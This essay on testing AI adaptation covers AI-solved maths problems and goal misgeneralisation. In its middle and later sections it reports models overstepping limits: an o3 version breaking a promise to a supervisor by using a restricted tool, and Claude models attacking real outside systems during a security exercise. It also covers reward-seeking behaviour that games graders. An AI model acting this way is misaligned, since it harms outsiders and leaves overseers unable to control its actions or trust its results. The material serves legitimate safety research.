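People can produce an answer that nobody knew without going far beyond what they already know. If someone makes up two fifty-digit numbers, their product is almost certainly not in any training set or known to the developers, but a short program can calculate it. The engineer's classifier likewise labels photographs that nobody has labelled before.

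Unsolved problems differ from these examples because people have tried the known methods and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they tried and in which direction. Noga Alon thinks that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, believes that most of them were trying to prove the conjecture. He argues that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Few people, if any, met all four conditions.

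Unsolved problems are disproportionately those that expose weaknesses in how people work. Timothy Gowers suggests that AI has an advantage on some kinds of problem because it has encyclopaedic knowledge and the time to pursue unlikely ideas. Solving such a problem shows that a system can do something people had not managed, but the problem may have been much closer to the system's training than to any one mathematician's.

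Models have also practised mathematics heavily, and computers can check the answers. ARC Prize used these two features to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's contrasting results in proofs and games. The three discoveries are therefore strong evidence that models can go beyond known results in mathematics, but weaker evidence that they can do so in fields with less practice material and slower feedback.

Another objection is that the models only recombined existing ideas. The usual reply is that people do the same. Erdős built his grid from facts about sums of two squares that number theorists already knew, and it still counts as a discovery. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation if a human had written it. Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". The reply seems right, since a rule that excluded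 recombination would exclude most human mathematics. But some recombinations are much harder to find than others, so the fact that both people and models recombine ideas doesn't show that their discoveries go equally far.

### Successes and attempts

Wood noted that a solved problem doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Suppose one model solves 40 problems out of 50 and another solves 40 out of 4,000. If their developers announce only the solutions, the two records look the same. Daniel Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics to that point had come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

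OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is an exception because it included the number of problems attempted. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, including the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate was therefore about 9%.

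The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, since an easier list would have produced a higher rate. The failures are weak evidence against the model's ability, because people had not solved those problems either. But the total shows that the model could not solve every problem it was given, and Fortnow adds that none of the results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

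Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Alex Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimates each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that estimate covers only successful attempts, and failed attempts took equally long, the computing used per solved problem was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

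### Turning discoveries into a measurement

To measure how far a model can go beyond its training, a tester could publish a list of unsolved problems before anyone runs the model, limit computing and human help, and report every attempt. Experts would then grade how much each solution differs from earlier methods.

Gowers describes a possible scale for the grading, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It measures a proof by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes $k$ bits to write down, and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

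$$2^k + t$$

The first term is $2^k$ because an expert without the $k$ bits of hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. The difficulty is 1,224 with 10 bits of hints and 200 units of time, and over a billion with 30 bits and the same time. Chollet's relative complexity has a similar form, but it measures what is missing from the training solution, while Gowers measures what is missing from an expert's knowledge.

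For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That takes only one bit, but he would count it as more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. The second hint would be to generalise the best known construction. The third, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number systems of increasing degree. An expert might need more hints, but Gowers guesses their total length would be fairly short. He expects Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would have needed much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas.

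These are one mathematician's guesses, made after he had seen the proofs. A more reliable method would be to give the hints one at a time to experts who hadn't seen the solution and record how many they needed to find it. This would be slow, and it would soon be hard to find experts who hadn't heard how a famous result was obtained. The method would also measure how far a result is from what experts know, which may differ from what the model learned.

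Existing collections meet only some of these conditions. Bloom's website publicly lists Erdős's problems, and in April 2026 he named the unit distance problem among his top ten, about a month before OpenAI announced the solution. That is good evidence that he didn't choose the problem to suit the model. But a public list doesn't limit how much computing anyone uses or make them report failures. The prizes Erdős offered, 500 dollars in this case, are only a rough guide to how much a problem interested him. OpenAI's *Conclusion* page lists a February 2026 publication of its model's proof attempts for the First Proof challenge, which set expert-level problems. This goes some way towards reporting every attempt. The October release has a total and an estimate of computing, but no grades for distance.

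Outsiders also couldn't repeat the October attempts, because OpenAI had not released the model. AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, asks companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group mainly wants people to understand the resulting mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes a partial response, in which outside experts organise groups to study new results. Such groups would be well placed to judge how far a proof departs from earlier work.

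### Choosing experiments

In the natural sciences, an answer usually needs an experiment before it counts as a discovery. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes agents that searched data from millions of brain cells. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that the analysis took 32 minutes and identified possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test. Until scientists test these leads, nobody knows how many are right, so they are weaker evidence than a computer-checked proof.

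A tester could instead measure how well a system decides what to try next, by giving it and human experts the same open research questions and the same budget for experiments.

This would come closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a list of solved problems does, because it would measure how much experience a system needs as well as whether it succeeds. In a field with a large literature, though, the system might rely heavily on what it had already learned to choose a good experiment. Similar tasks in a science with much less published work would show how well it chooses when it has less to draw on.

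## Does coping with new situations mean doing what was wanted?

A test of adaptation counts how often a system reaches the tester's goal, such as finishing a level or proving a theorem. A low score can mean that the system couldn't cope with the new situation, or that it kept its skills but used them for an unintended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation can happen because training may fit several goals equally well, just as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits many rules.

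### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that ran to the end would earn the same points.

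The researchers then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the test for "no domains of stupidity", later repeated the experiment with colleagues (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins. A program that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the far wall while the coin was visible behind it.

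A tester who measured only the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles and reaching the end would give it a good score. A tester who counted coins would see a poor result but not the reason for it. Another agent that ran straight for every coin but fell into the lava in 41% of levels would also have a coin score of about 59%, but it would need practice at jumping, while the original agent needs to learn what to aim for. More skill might not help the original agent at all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if an agent plans with a wrong idea of what earns reward, a better model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

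Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two failures by behaviour. They compare how likely a path would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if the system had fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. On paths they constructed on a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a path that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

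It is harder to tell which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been aiming for the end wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward made its highest predictions for positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those predictions.

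Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But developers have to realise that the coin's position matters before they can vary it. Once they have, a moved coin is no longer new by Chollet's developer-aware standard.

### Shields, trees and a false guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system has the abilities needed to do the intended task in the new situation. Their provisional test for an ability is whether a little tuning can bring it out.

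In one of their examples, an agent earned points for collecting apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps didn't do this.

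Another agent learned while it worked and earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Under SAIL-ON's comparison of early and late performance, this agent could count as having recovered, even though it had caused the damage itself. When the researchers changed the rules so that an empty forest could not regrow, the agent drove the trees to extinction.

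A third agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, and kept following it even though it could observe that it was losing points. Because it was so good at following, it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

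The researchers came across this last case in an existing agent. They had designed many of their other examples to produce the effect, so those show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how common it is.

### Aiming at the grade

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its answers. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model doesn't have to cheat. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could rig the tests for its code but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader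 would probably catch the cheating.

To separate the two aims, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers didn't simply put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they define the grader gap as

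$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is some behaviour, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model shows it. In the first term the model believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developers $D$ prefer the opposite, and in the second term it believes the reverse.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

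| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its promise, since it usually did so when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On tests of coding style, the grader gap also tended to grow during training, though the amount varied by test. The method gave sensible results on a model with a known tendency. The gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its tests and 33 points for the ordinary version.

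The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the results differ.

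### Could broader training spread the wrong aim?

More varied training helped in CoinRun, but theoretical work suggests that it could make reward-seeking more common. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks, divided evenly among several kinds. A habit that works for only one kind can earn reward on 1,000 tasks if there are ten kinds, but on only ten tasks if there are 1,000 kinds. The strategy of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward on all 10,000 tasks in both cases, so greater variety favours it over narrow habits.

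*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate if training is diverse enough, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

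The argument applies equally to useful general strategies, such as reading instructions carefully, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking will win. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it compared earlier and later stages of one run, not narrow and broad training. Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on real training runs, which supports their account of how traits spread but doesn't establish that variety has made any leading model seek reward. Researchers could test the prediction directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and comparing their grader gaps.

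If the prediction is correct, developers who broaden training to improve adaptation could also spread an unwanted aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that this aim would be hard to remove by adding more examples. A developer can add levels in which running to the end no longer earns points, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn high reward on any added example. Such a model may also do well on a test of adaptation, since the test has a grader too.

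### A simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The models found ways to keep working in a situation the designers had not planned, so they might have scored well on a test of skill alone. But they tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

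Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence to test whether a mistaken belief fully explained what the models did. If it did, better evidence should have changed their behaviour. One model more readily acknowledged possible harm when there were clearer signs that the situation was real, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another had stopped during the actual incident as soon as it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns. A third had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.

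The incidents therefore seem to involve both problems that Anthropic identifies, biased reasoning and recklessness. They are not a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. But in a properly sealed exercise, "solve it" and "solve it without harming outsiders" lead to the same score, so success can't show which of the two a model has learned.

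### Scoring the goal and the decision to ask

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, write that people need to know whether a general system would adapt its behaviour in new situations without changing its core values. Testing this requires situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions. In CoinRun, a tester could put the coin behind the agent and record separately how well it avoids obstacles and whether it turns back for the coin. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measure how far an agent departs from its original objective over time.

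A test should also give credit for stopping or asking when the goal is unclear. Suppose the right action earns 1 point, the wrong one costs $L$ points, and asking earns $a$. A system that has a probability $p$ of choosing correctly should ask if

$$p < \frac{a + L}{1 + L}$$

A system can't raise its score by asking questions if mistakes lose no points and questions earn none. But if a correct response earns 1 point, a mistake loses 4, and a question earns half a point, the system should ask unless it is at least 90% sure it is right.

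Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that can ask in this way. Their algorithm compared pictures from the new CoinRun levels with pictures from the training levels and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person then told it which was right. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of the levels, while a version that pursued both goals without asking got it in 65.42%. The ordinary agent got it in 59.13%, but part of the asking agent's gain over it may have come from 100,000 steps of practice in levels with moved coins, which the ordinary agent never had.

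A system should get credit for asking a question only when the question is useful. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a calculation. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" They also warn that a system that acts only when all its candidate goals agree may be too cautious.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has added an exercise that a model can't solve without going outside the permitted scope. A reward-seeking model might leave it unsolved only because it guesses that the grader wants it to. The result would be more convincing if the tester also varied what the model believed about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

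### When nobody has decided what is wanted

In some new situations there may be no intended goal to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines, and its training didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered. Armstrong and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for changes so great that old concepts no longer apply. The lack of an intended goal is a serious problem for tests of unforeseen situations, because a designer can't have decided what she wants in a situation she never imagined.

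The objection doesn't apply to every new situation. In CoinRun, the researchers wanted the coin wherever it was, and a company running a security exercise doesn't want its model to attack strangers, even if the instructions don't mention them. Before a test, several people could independently write down what the designer would want in each changed situation. The tester could then score the system's goal where they agree and give it credit for asking a useful question where they don't. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that has always booked restaurants for Alice and her friends. When a pandemic begins, it can't infer from past bookings whether she still wants to meet in person, but it can ask her.
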